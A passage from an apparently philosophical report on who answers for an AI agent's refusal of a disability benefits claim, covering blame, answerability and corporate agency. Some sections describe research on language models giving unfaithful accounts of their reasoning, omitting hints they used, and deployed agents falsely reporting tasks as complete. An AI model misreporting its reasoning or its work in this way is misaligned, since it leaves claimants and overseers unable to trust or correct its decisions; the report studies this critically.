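Neither side discusses approvals. If the AI agent had approved Amira's claim, nobody would have borne the weight of that decision either. The numbered argument therefore implies that the department would have wronged her by paying her, which hardly anyone will believe. The difference seems to be that a refusal places a burden on her that somebody ought to be able to justify to her. If so, a department could leave approvals to the machine and keep its officials for the refusals, and the eight claimants in every hundred would lose much less.

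### Whether the wrong is only conventional

After raising his doubt about tools, Sparrow fell back on the argument that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies have differed over which treatments of the dead count as honouring and which as mutilation. A public opinion survey had found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow took this as evidence that, as things stand, sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. This argument applies whether or not the robot is a tool, because an officer can express contempt through his choice of tool.

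He admitted that this made the case much weaker than opponents of such weapons would like. If the wrong depends on what people feel, it may disappear when they get used to the machines, and the armies and departments that introduce the machines will be helping them do so. Feelings also differ from one use to another. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI. She treats the result as a sign of how little people trust one another. She may be right, but an argument from public feeling can't easily dismiss the feelings that go against it. Skerker and colleagues also want the survey data examined critically before anyone treats it as decisive.

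Sparrow can reply that convention determines only which acts express contempt, while the duty not to show contempt is deeper and changes far less. The reply is good only as long as the convention lasts. Until then, it gives some reason not to use a machine where people would take its use as an insult, though perhaps not a strong enough reason to outweigh many lives.

Amira's complaint does not have to rest on convention. In a country where everyone had grown up with automated benefits decisions and nobody felt insulted by them, a refused claimant would still have no one who had judged her case and could tell her why. She might not mind, but getting used to doing without something does not show that a person never had a claim to it.

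### Which decisions the argument covers

A narrower version of the numbered argument survives the objections. A person has a complaint if a decision goes seriously against her and rests on a judgment about her in particular, and if no one capable of moral understanding made that judgment or adopted it as their own. The complaint may be outweighed, and whether it also entitles her to question the decider depends on accepting something like Darwall's theory.

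Criminal sentencing is the clearest case. It involves judgment and force, so the argument about permissions a judge cannot transfer supports the same conclusion as Susienka's, and the defendant is alive and present to ask for reasons. In medicine, much depends on which decision the machine takes over. A system that finds a tumour on a scan does not decide what should happen to the patient, but one that refuses her an operation because her chances are too poor to justify the cost does, and a doctor or an official should make that judgment instead. The same distinction applies to benefits decisions, where a clerk could look up some answers but someone has to judge others. The case against autonomous weapons is less secure. An enemy who is about to die was never going to get an answer, so the case has to rely on the disputed account of what soldiers permit each other to do, or on public revulsion.

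If the claim to a human decider belongs to the decision subject, she can presumably give it up. Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, and has in mind those whom human courts have treated with prejudice. But a case Sparrow describes should make courts cautious about relying on such choices. Civilians in a war zone might say they prefer robots to the armed, badly trained and perhaps racist nineteen-year-olds whom the invading army would otherwise send. Their preference is rational, but it hardly amounts to consent, because the army created both dangers. A defendant who picks the machine because the local judges are harsh to people of her race is in much the same position, and the court still owes her a fair judge even though her choice is sensible.

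## Whether the machine or the organisation behind it can be addressed

The AI agent, not Hale, decided Amira's claim, and it will reply if she types a question into the department's chat window. She could also write to or sue the department, which bought the system. If she can properly address either the agent or the department, she may not need an individual official.

### What an AI agent can do when someone objects

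Today's AI agents can do much of what a good official does. If Amira asks why her doctor's letter made no difference, an agent built on a language model (software trained on a large amount of text to produce text) can find the letter in her file and reply that it includes a diagnosis but not how far she can walk. If she sends a better letter, the agent can reassess the claim and reverse the refusal. If the agent missed a page, it can produce an apology that is probably more gracious than one Hale would write.

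For Darwall, address also requires that whoever Amira questions can accept her authority to ask and treat it as a reason to answer. A courteous reply is weak evidence of this ability, because the department could probably make the same agent dismiss every objection by rewriting its instructions. Shoemaker would add that whoever she addresses must be able to care about what happened to her.

The exchange also has to bind the addressee afterwards. An official who promises to look at the new letter by Friday wrongs Amira if he forgets. The department can give the agent a record of its promises, but if the department switches to another company's model on Thursday, it alone is left to keep the promise.

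### Explanation, justification and the reasons a model gives

Suppose an engineer deletes the words "may manage some part-time work" from the doctor's letter and reruns the file, and Amira's score rises from 57 to 61, above the cut-off of 60. The engineer now knows what produced the refusal, but not whether those words should count against someone who can manage two hours on a good day. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, follows Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer in holding that a justification appeals to standards outside the system, such as the rules of the benefit scheme and their purpose. Someone who knows nothing about software could therefore justify the refusal.

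A language model can also write a justification, but the reasons it gives may have played no part in the decision, as in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument about courts. Suppose the agent writes that Amira can walk 200 metres, and she sends evidence that she can't. If the remark about part-time work is what lowered her score, the refusal will stand, and the agent can write a different reason each time she disproves one.

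In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models accurately report how they reach their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hint for brevity.

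In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That account justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

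Newer models have since replaced these and may report their reasoning better. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, a low rate but one that is hard to explain by guessing. People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, though none mentioned its position when asked why.

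The machine is easier to check than the official in one respect, because the department can run Amira's file a thousand times with one fact altered and see whether the reason the agent gave her affects the outcome. Nobody can test Hale's colleagues this way. Amira can't run the test herself, so she depends on the department to check the reasons she receives.

### Exempting the machine, or blaming it

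Tollon uses the distinction between explanation and justification in a wider argument that people should take the objective attitude to AI systems. He treats these systems much as Strawson treated small children, whose own nature exempts them from blame, and he examines whether the exemption holds for each sense of responsibility. He argues that what an AI system does is not attributable to it, because it cares about nothing and any values it has come from the people who designed and deployed it. It is not answerable, because it makes no judgments that anyone could ask it to defend. It is not accountable, because it cannot weigh other people's interests and so cannot show those people too little regard. It is natural to feel angry at a phone that freezes during a purchase, but it would be absurd to take revenge on it.

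Tollon's claim that AI systems could only provide technical explanations is out of date, because Amira's agent can discuss the benefits rules in ordinary language and set her interests against other considerations. He could reply that listing interests is not weighing them. The experiments with hints give him some support, since they show how much a written argument can differ from whatever determines the answer, though they don't show that this is always so. Tollon also concludes that AI does not undermine people's practices of holding each other responsible. But if Amira should not resent the machine, that conclusion depends on there being someone else she can hold responsible, and there may not be.

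Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, reject the first of Tollon's exemptions. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi. Both care only about profit. Each is hurrying down a narrow lane at night and finds a man lying in the road. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so each runs him over. Travis is plainly ruthless, and the three philosophers see no good reason to judge Tesber differently.

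Their argument relies on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that a person is blameworthy if she behaves badly because she lacks a desire for what is right or good. The argument therefore requires that Tesber be able to have desires. On one theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a learning system that strengthens whatever behaviour brings it about, and many AI systems learn in this way. Two other theories define desires by the behaviour they cause or have the function of causing, and Tesber seems to meet those definitions too. Only a theory that ties desire to feelings of pleasure leaves open whether Tesber can have desires.

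The missing desire must also explain what Tesber did. An absence explains something only if the missing thing could easily have been there. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens did not grant eternal life to everything on Earth cannot. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. Altehenger and colleagues do not have to blame toddlers and dogs, because nobody could easily have given a toddler or a dog that desire.

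This last step is odd because it makes Tesber blameworthy partly on the grounds that somebody else could so easily have made it better, which sounds like a reason to blame that other party. Altehenger and colleagues answer a related objection, that robots resemble manipulated people, by pointing out that a ruthless man is ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so. That seems right about the word "ruthless". If the department's agent learned to close cases quickly and was indifferent to whether claimants were eligible, Amira could sincerely call it callous.

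Blaming the machine would not do her much good. The blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend is a negative assessment and disapproval, without resentment. They say it does not imply that the machine deserves punishment or has a duty to justify itself. By blaming the machine, a person can protest, show what she values, and start a conversation with other people about what happened. None of this requires the machine to reply, so Altehenger and colleagues can be right about Tesber and Tollon can also be right that nobody can demand a justification from it.

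### The point of asking a machine why

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, thinks it is worth demanding answers from machines even though they are not moral agents. He starts from John Danaher's worry that automation cuts people off from what happens to them and around them, and suggests that being able to ask machines for answers is one way to stay connected. He imagines an elderly woman who asks her robotic assistant why her lights dim in the evening. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. She gets this answer without learning how the software works, which she doesn't want to know.

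Tigard takes as his model Michael McKenna's account of responsibility as a conversation. Someone does something of moral significance, the person affected holds him responsible, and he responds with a justification, an excuse or just an acknowledgment. If a man asks his friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Sorry, I have a cold" is a much better answer than "Because I need to breathe", which is accurate but useless. Tigard suggests that a machine could likewise satisfy many demands for answers without reporting exactly how it works.

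The assistant in this example works for the woman, who may also own it, and if she dislikes its answer she can set the lights to dim later. The benefits agent works for the department, which may be satisfied if Amira accepts a soothing answer and drops the matter. Tigard admits that answerable machines might deceive people, and limits his proposal to devices that individuals use directly and regularly. His proposal is sensible within those limits. It gives Amira a reason to want a working chat window, where she could learn tonight that a page is missing instead of waiting six weeks for a letter.

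In one case from *Should Care Robots Answer?* (Kropf, 2026), a robot called NAO leads a discussion in a care home and reveals things that a resident, Tom, would have wanted kept private. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from the robot itself, because its conduct affected his interests. If the robot says "I'm sorry, Tom", Kropf counts that as an answer, although the words express no remorse and nobody can hold the robot accountable.

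Kropf holds that a good answer must be sincere. He suggests that a robot might be sincere in a minimal sense if its statements reliably reflect the processes that guide its actions, but not in the stronger sense that involves reflection or moral commitment. The findings about hints suggest that language models may not be sincere even in the minimal sense. A model's account of itself can be wrong even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Kropf is persuasive that Tom's question makes sense, but Tom seems to be entitled to an answer from someone, and the robot's reply may be only a step towards that.

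In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025), Jan-Willem van der Rijt, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Bram Vaassen argue that such exchanges can harm the person who asks. They use a second-personal account of dignity close to Darwall's, in which respecting someone presupposes that they can recognise one's own authority in return. Chatbots imitate people well enough that users show them this respect, but chatbots cannot reciprocate it. Van der Rijt and his colleagues conclude that a person who treats a chatbot this way fails, to a small but real extent, to respect herself. They apply the argument to customer service and advice as well as to AI companions.

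Amira probably does not lower herself by typing "please". People are polite to machines out of habit, and she might use the chat window exactly as she would use a search page. The argument that she does lower herself is stronger if the chat window is her only way to contest the refusal. If she must keep describing her pain to something that cannot recognise her right to be heard until the score changes, the department has made her plead with no one there to hear her. That is a complaint against the department, and it would be equally valid if the chatbot were always kind.

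### Who owes the explanation

Engineers usually defend explainable AI by arguing that people ought to understand the tools they use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) accepts this argument and traces it to Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for an action only if they know what they are doing. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system reached it does not fully know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh's second argument is that people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. The judge would therefore owe the defendant an explanation of his sentence even if she were satisfied with the score herself.

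On this view, only humans can really give reasons, and a system's technical explanations matter because they help its users give them. The system doesn't need to supply a complete causal history, because people never give each other one. They select what the other person wants and needs to know, so the system only has to be transparent enough for somebody to do that. The view also sets a limit on automation. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should allow systems, such as some in warfare and high-speed trading, that act so fast that the question "Why?" always comes too late.

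Tigard objects that by turning to human proxies, Coeckelbergh gives up the direct exchange between the one who acted and the one affected. That is a loss, but it counts against Coeckelbergh only if the machine could have taken part in such an exchange. A more serious problem is that Coeckelbergh assumes machines cannot give reasons so that he can proceed with his argument, and he declines to decide whether this assumption rests on metaphysics or on social convention. But his claim about what Amira is owed does not depend on the assumption. If she is entitled to reasons because the refusal affects her, she is entitled to them no matter who or what can give them.

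Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, offers a practical three-part test drawn from the study of government. An agent is accountable to a forum, meaning the people entitled to judge it, if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun uses "accountable" more broadly than this report does, to cover answering questions as well as facing sanctions. He finds all three parts in Magna Carta. Under the 1215 charter, the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number to watch over the king. Any four could bring him a complaint and claim redress, and if he did not provide it, the twenty-five could use force.

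Much of today's AI fails this test, according to Kun, because people cannot question it, discuss anything with it or sanction it. Amira can request information from her agent and argue with it, which may even change the result, but she can't sanction it. The department can retrain the agent or switch it off, and Kun wants sanctions to lead to improvements of this kind. But the agent has no interests that a sanction could threaten, unless one takes the talk of its desires very seriously. In practice, people using Kun's own mechanisms mostly question the developers and operators.

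They also leave open who the forum is. Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. Outside researchers checked whether the software treated different groups fairly, agreed to give the company thirty days to fix any problems before they published, and passed it. By Kun's analysis, the audit left out the discussion stage, which he says people often neglect. The applicants were also not the forum. A rejected applicant might welcome the audit, but she could not use it to question anyone. Likewise, an auditor could establish that the refusals made by Amira's department were accurate, and Amira would still have nobody to ask about hers.

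### A moral agent that feels nothing

Better machines might remove some of these obstacles. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that present AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and respond to moral reasons only minimally. But she holds that moral agency does not require consciousness, so an AI system could in principle become a moral agent without feeling anything. Such a system would understand moral claims and act on them. She asks whether people should then be indifferent to whether it or a human makes moral decisions.

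Semler's answer depends on the decision. In one example, a mechanic has to choose whether to move Mel up the queue because her cat is sick. Mel needs somebody to consider her claim fairly and to be responsible if things go wrong, and an artificial moral agent could do that as well as a human. In another, a military commander has to choose whether to send Eleanor on a mission that may kill her. Here Semler thinks it matters that the commander can share a soldier's trust, feel the weight of the order and feel bad if it was wrong. A machine that feels nothing could sincerely acknowledge its fault, but it could not express pain about it.

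Amira's case falls between these. She does not need a relationship with whoever assesses her, so a one-off decision on her claim looks more like the mechanic's case. If Semler is right, an artificial moral agent could answer her question with a justification that was really its own, and it could also be to blame. But if she had gone six months without heating because of a careless mistake, she might want somebody to feel bad about it, which the agent could not do.

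Semler also assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged, so people could destroy her artificial agents, or punish them for things they hadn't done, without wronging them. Darwall's theory does not seem to allow for an agent that can be held to account but cannot be wronged, because on his view anyone whom Amira can properly hold to account has the same basic authority to make claims on her. Semler notes that philosophers influenced by Kant may reject her assumption for this sort of reason. If they are right, a department that built a machine its claimants could really address would also have to answer to that machine.

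### The organisation as a party to the conversation

People already address one kind of non-human agent, the corporation, as if it could wrong them. In April 2017, security officers seriously injured David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, while dragging him off a United Airlines flight. Much of the resulting anger was directed at United itself, and it grew when the airline at first tried to blame Dr Dao. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm use the case to introduce a second-personal account of corporate moral agency. On their account, whether a corporation is a moral agent depends on whether it can take part properly in an exchange with the people who hold it responsible, while earlier accounts mostly focused on whether it can reason and pursue goals of its own. They do not claim that any actual firm meets their standard.

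Outsiders must first be able to form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the corporation itself. Sceptics say that "United" is only shorthand for various people who work at the airline. Morrison and colleagues reply that people may often use the name that way, but they need only be able to mean the airline itself sometimes. Directing resentment at the organisation is easier when it is large and its procedures outlast its staff. But when a small Colorado bakery refused to sell wedding cakes to same-sex couples, people mostly blamed the owner.

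The corporation must also be open to address. Amira can speak to Hale in person, but she can speak to an organisation only through a channel such as a contact form, social media or a court, which Morrison and colleagues call a forum. Everyone affected, or someone representing them, must have access to at least one forum, so a firm that listens only at shareholder meetings does not meet this requirement. What people say in the forum must also reach the firm's decision-making bodies. If a company hires somebody to read Twitter comments but has no procedure for passing them on, the commenters are talking about the company among themselves rather than addressing it.

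An AI agent in a chat window could easily fail in the same way. It might deal with each objection competently, reversing some refusals and upholding others, while nobody in charge at the department learned that four hundred claimants had complained about the same rule. The department could avoid this by having officials review the objections and report to whoever sets policy.

The most demanding condition is that the corporation must be able to recognise authority, giving weight to a claim because of who makes it and not only because of the consequences of ignoring it. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, that runs good schools in poor countries and discovers that one of its staff has abused some of the children. It weighs justice for the victims against the money it would lose in a scandal, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason, choose and revise its goals, but when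 it deliberates, the children matter only for their effect on its mission. A benefits department that corrected its mistakes only when a newspaper took an interest in them would fail in the same way.

Finally, the corporation has to respond suitably. It must be able to justify what it did, which requires somebody with the authority to speak for it. If it can't justify its action, it must admit the fault, make amends and commit to doing better. A firm whose policy is always to deny liability cannot do this. Courts can still make such a firm pay, but nobody can have the conversation with it that Morrison and colleagues describe.

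A department could meet all of these conditions, which would make it a better candidate than the machine. It has a budget, a history and a future in which to keep its promises. It chose the system and set the cut-off, and it can change both. Amira could fairly ask it to defend these choices, and it could have good answers.

The refusal of Amira's own claim is a harder case. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold a judgment that none of its members holds. If a jury can do that, perhaps the department can judge that Amira is not disabled enough, although nobody who works there has considered the question. Its rules treat the AI agent's assessment as the department's decision, much as a jury's rules turn twelve votes into a verdict. But the jury's verdict is made from the jurors' own judgments. Morrison and colleagues likewise think that the best case for corporate deliberation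 rests on members who can each consider a claim from the other person's point of view, and on procedures that combine their conclusions. When the department has an AI agent assess claims instead, its procedures have no members' conclusions to combine. The department can still deliberate about its policies, but the case for saying it deliberated about Amira is much weaker than if Hale and two colleagues had discussed her file.

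### Whether an organisation can be sorry

Some philosophers think that organisations cannot be proper targets of blame because they cannot feel anything. Amy Sepinwall argues that people blame wrongdoers to make them feel guilt, and that this discomfort leads them to change. Shoemaker argues that angry blame seeks remorse, which he defines as "the painful acknowledgement of what I did to you from your perspective". A firm may behave as a guilty person would, but in Shoemaker's view nothing painless could replace remorse.

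Morrison and colleagues answer Sepinwall by asking whether discomfort is part of blame or merely a useful effect of it. If people blame a firm only because a painful response would improve its behaviour, they are managing it, and so taking the objective attitude towards it. Morrison and colleagues answer Shoemaker by pointing out that nobody has direct access to another person's remorse either, so we rely on signs that are hard to fake. A firm that admits fault, pays compensation and rewrites its procedures at some expense has given such a sign, and Shoemaker allows that something like this might be possible.

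The second answer addresses only half of his argument. It shows that Amira could have as much evidence of a department's sincerity as of a person's, but not that sincerity is the same thing in both. If remorse is a kind of pain, the best possible evidence that the department has changed is still not evidence of remorse. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess would say that this doesn't matter, because a corporation can have everything that makes guilt valuable. It can believe that it was responsible, focus on its own failings, make amends and reform whatever led to the wrong. Semler accepts that this is enough for a corporation to be responsible, but not that it gives people all they want. After an oil spill, a company can pay, submit to sanctions and review its safety procedures, and people may still want someone to take in what happened and feel terrible about it.

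An organisation has an advantage over a machine here, because it contains people. Semler makes this point about juries. A jury as a group feels nothing when it convicts an innocent man, but each juror can feel something. Similarly, the director of the benefits department can be ashamed of what the department did and tell Amira so. The shame belongs to the director rather than to the department that acted, but it is at least connected to the act if the director helped to make the policy.

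Amira can sue the department, but whether she can also forgive it depends partly on what she would be forgiving. On Strawson's account, forgiving the department would mean accepting that it has repudiated the attitude it showed her. An organisation can show an attitude through its rules. A department that has Hale sign decisions he has not read shows indifference to claimants, and it can repudiate that indifference by admitting it, changing the rule and paying for the harm. The department would still lack remorse as Shoemaker defines it, so those who think forgiveness requires such remorse will call her response something else, such as reconciliation. But she could have a good reason to stop resenting the department, beyond being tired of anger, and stopping for that reason seems close enough to forgiveness to deserve the name.

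Whether an apology from the department disowns what it did depends largely on its motive. In 2015 Muhtar Kent, then chief executive of Coca-Cola, admitted fault and promised more openness after criticism of the firm's approach to obesity research. Morrison and colleagues think this was arguably a sincere acknowledgment. By contrast, a communications specialist said United apologised to Dr Dao through gritted teeth. If the department apologises because its lawyers expect to lose, Amira can take the money, but the department has not disowned what it did.

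Even if Amira forgave the policy, that would not cover the refusal of her claim. The department, like Hale, has no attitude towards her in particular that it could repudiate in apologising for the refusal. She might find an apology for the policy enough. But a claimant who wants to hear that somebody misjudged her, and now sees it, cannot get that from the department unless a person there judged her.

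## Whether a human can answer for a decision she did not make

Shoemaker and Smith both hold that a person can answer only for what reflects his own judgment, so on their views Hale cannot answer for the refusal. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects this condition and argues that a person can owe an answer for a harm that reflects neither her judgment nor her fault. If he is right, the department could provide someone who owes Amira an answer, even though nobody there decided her claim.

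### Strict moral answerability

Kiener keeps Smith's definition of answering as giving one's justifying reasons for one's attitudes or conduct, but he proposes a new condition for when someone owes an answer. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). He calls this strict moral answerability because both clauses can hold without negligence or ill will. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who doesn't meet it may still owe an answer.

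The main example comes from Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck*, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, a feeling that people can have only about their own actions. A passenger beside the driver may be horrified, but he will not feel agent-regret unless he thinks he could have prevented the accident. Williams thought that friends will rightly try to talk the driver out of the feeling, but that they would have doubts about a driver who let them do so too easily.

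Kiener argues that the child's parents may demand an answer from the driver, because he caused the death and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. If he was careful, he can answer briefly that he did his best, that it wasn't enough, and that the rest was beyond his control. He should also assure them that he meant no harm and acknowledge his part in what happened. Even if the parents already know that he drove carefully, he owes it to them to say so himself, because they are asking for something other than information, which the police could supply.

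### Gardner on unmet reasons

Most people would think badly of a driver who shrugged and called the death bad luck. But they might only be expecting him to be kind, as they might expect of anyone who met the parents that day. To show that the driver owes the parents something, Kiener uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing. He could take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

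In *What is tort law for?*, Gardner used this idea, which he called the continuity thesis, to explain part of why the law makes people repair the wrongs they do. The thesis is controversial among lawyers. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* calls it enormously influential and lists John Goldberg, Benjamin Zipursky and Victor Tadros among its critics.

Kiener argues that the lorry driver must at least not dismiss the death as nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the parents and so harm them further. By answering them, the driver accepts that the accident has connected him to people who were strangers, and that they, who bear most of the harm, now have a right to demand something from him. Kiener says this argument is not conclusive, but he offers strict moral answerability as the best explanation of what people expect after such an accident.

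The lorry case is not quite like the beach case. The father did not do what he had reason to do, but the driver had an obligation to take care and met it. Kiener replies that what happened still differed from what the driver's precautions aimed at. It may be simpler to say that the driver had two reasons, to be careful and not to kill the child, and that he acted on the first but failed to satisfy the second. People take care in order not to hurt anyone, so it would be odd if the reason not to hurt the child lapsed once the care had failed.

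The continuity thesis also limits whom a department can choose as its stand-in. Psarras thinks a virtue of the thesis is that it explains why the later duty falls on the same person as the earlier one, since the later duty continues or replaces the earlier one. Whoever owes Amira the next best thing must therefore have already owed her something. If Hale's job was only to sign letters, someone else had the duty to assess Amira's claim fairly, and that person still has whatever remains of it.

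### Answerability without liability

Lawyers call liability "strict" when it does not depend on intention or negligence. Gardner imagines a woman who spends a whole day wrapping a man in cotton wool, and he has an unprecedented allergic reaction to it. Under strict liability for injuring him, she could be liable despite her care, which Gardner says the law treats as irrelevant.

Under strict moral answerability, care does not remove the duty to answer, but the driver can avoid blame, and perhaps any duty to pay, by showing that he was careful. This resembles a reverse burden of proof, where a defendant has to prove something that the prosecution would normally have to disprove. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on such rules from criminal law. A similar rule would help Amira, who can't see how the department works, because she would not have to prove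 that anyone was negligent before someone had to talk to her.

### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. In his view, a harm reflects someone's judgment only if, looking back, she still endorses her reasons for what she did, or it makes sense for her to change how she makes such decisions. The driver had no reason to hit the child, and since he drove well, he has nothing to change. Shoemaker also argues that people can answer for what they did only if they had access to the reasons against it. They need both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so. The driver had no such opportunity because the accident was unforeseeable.

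In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) set out Kiener's reply. He accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but he thinks an earlier opportunity is enough. A driver who has his brakes checked and slows down near a school is responding to the reasons against running over children before any particular child steps into the road. Anyone with an obligation to guard against a kind of harm has had such an opportunity.

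The reply shows that the driver has something to say, but it also limits what he can say. His opportunity lay in his brakes and his speed, so he can give reasons for how he drove but not for the child's death. His answer is still complete, because nobody decided that the child should die. A benefit refusal is different, because there either were reasons for it or ought to have been.

The reply also sets a condition for stand-ins that the department could easily fail to meet. If Hale cannot change the agent's instructions, slow it down or stop it, his only earlier opportunity was to refuse the job of signing its letters, which leaves him only a little to answer for.

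### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks AI will leave many people responsible, whereas many philosophers worry that it will leave nobody responsible. In one example, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits new tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault. But each contributed to a kind of harm that they had an obligation to guard against, so each owes the victims an answer. The same may be true of the testers, the regulators, the safety consultants and the people who designed the warning lights.

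Kiener argues that a tester can owe an answer for a decision even if her part in it was tiny, because one person's greater responsibility does not leave less for others. A person either owes an answer or doesn't. A small contribution can make the duty less stringent, or make it fairer to ask someone else first, but it does not cancel the duty. Someone who contributed nothing, however, is not answerable. If Carol's faulty backup system would have sped up the car, but Dan's settings did so first, only Dan is answerable for the crash.

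The victims then have too many people to hold answerable, whereas philosophers had feared there would be none. They cannot question everybody, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick one person and let the rest go. Kiener thinks somebody can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility, because her declaration gives others permission to hold her answerable.

In practice, there may be fewer people to ask. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that an agent's decision may have no traceable causal connection to any particular human. Kiener could answer that a connection can exist even if nobody can trace it, but that would not help Amira find anyone to ask. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and it keeps operating after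 its owner has gone. If it started making bad decisions years later, there might be nobody left who was obliged to guard against them.

Amira's department still has its staff, so she could have thirty people to ask. The engineer could tell her about the training data, the tester about the tests, and the buyer about the contract, but she could hear from all thirty and still not learn what justified refusing her. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns crisis teams that work with swarms of machines, distinguishes cases where no human can legitimately take the blame for a harm from cases where people can't explain to others why a decision went as it did. The second problem can be just as serious when many people are answerable.

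### Answering for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues apply strict moral answerability to AI agents. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would defeat the point of the agent, but if she only reviewed the overall pattern now and then, she would notice some harms too late. Most of her control therefore has to come from what she sets up beforehand.

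A normative agenda sets out what an agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to the person it acts for. She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Much of the agenda's content comes from her roles. As a supervisor she has to make time for her students, and as a member of her institution she has to keep unpublished work confidential.

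An agent can go wrong through a series of sensible steps. In the example, it declines each meeting for a decent reason, because the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. A student who has lost his supervision can demand an answer from the professor, and so can a collaborator whose unpublished manuscript the agent passed on. They have standing because the agenda was supposed to protect their interests, even if the professor cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions.

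The professor has several possible replies. She can justify the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. She can offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have treated supervision differently but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She can deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that her role did not require her to guard against it. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. The test is whether her agenda was adequate for her position and whether she checked the results often enough for the risks involved, not whether she foresaw the particular message that did the damage.

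Baum and colleagues distinguish four constellations of responsibility:

- The professor set a reasonable agenda and checked it conscientiously, and harm happened anyway. She is answerable without being at fault.
- She was negligent in writing, checking or revising the agenda. She is answerable, and blame may be justified too.
- Her agenda was reasonable, but the system failed to follow it. The provider that built the system must answer.
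- Several agents or several supervisors were involved. Baum and colleagues leave these cases for later work.

The professor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, as Carol and Dan are.

A benefits department does not quite fit the scheme, because Baum and colleagues also exclude cases where the principal (the party that sets the agent to work) is an institution. Kiener (2023) had earlier included collectives among the parties responsible for harm caused by AI, so he presumably thinks the account can be extended to institutions. The question would then be who in the department occupies the professor's position. That person would have to be able to write and revise the agenda, which Hale cannot do in the original case.

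They also admit that a supervisor can write agendas and file inspection records that change nothing. They think a supervisor has a duty to hold off using a system that nobody can properly oversee. They cite a 2026 test of deployed agents in which Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported completing a task when the underlying system showed they had not. A supervisor who relied on such reports could sincerely give a claimant a false answer.

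Their account deliberately leaves blame and resentment aside. The professor owes reasons first, and the question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Kiener goes further and doubts that people with a fair and workable practice of answering to each other would still need blame, except where an inquiry uncovers fault. Setting blame aside suits the case of the lorry driver, and *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* likewise urges people to find ways to respond to those who cause faultless harm without blaming them. It suits a benefits department less well, because the department chose to let an AI agent make its decisions, whereas the driver did not choose to have an accident. Amira might resent the department's choice even if everyone involved was careful.

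According to Champagne (2025), Peter Königs accepts that robots can create responsibility gaps but denies that the gaps are a problem. Kiener, by contrast, thinks something would be missing if nobody were responsible, but that answers can supply it. Kiener's view would meet Amira's demands to question someone and to get a justification, but it leaves open whether there is anyone for her to blame or forgive.

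### When the refusal was wrong

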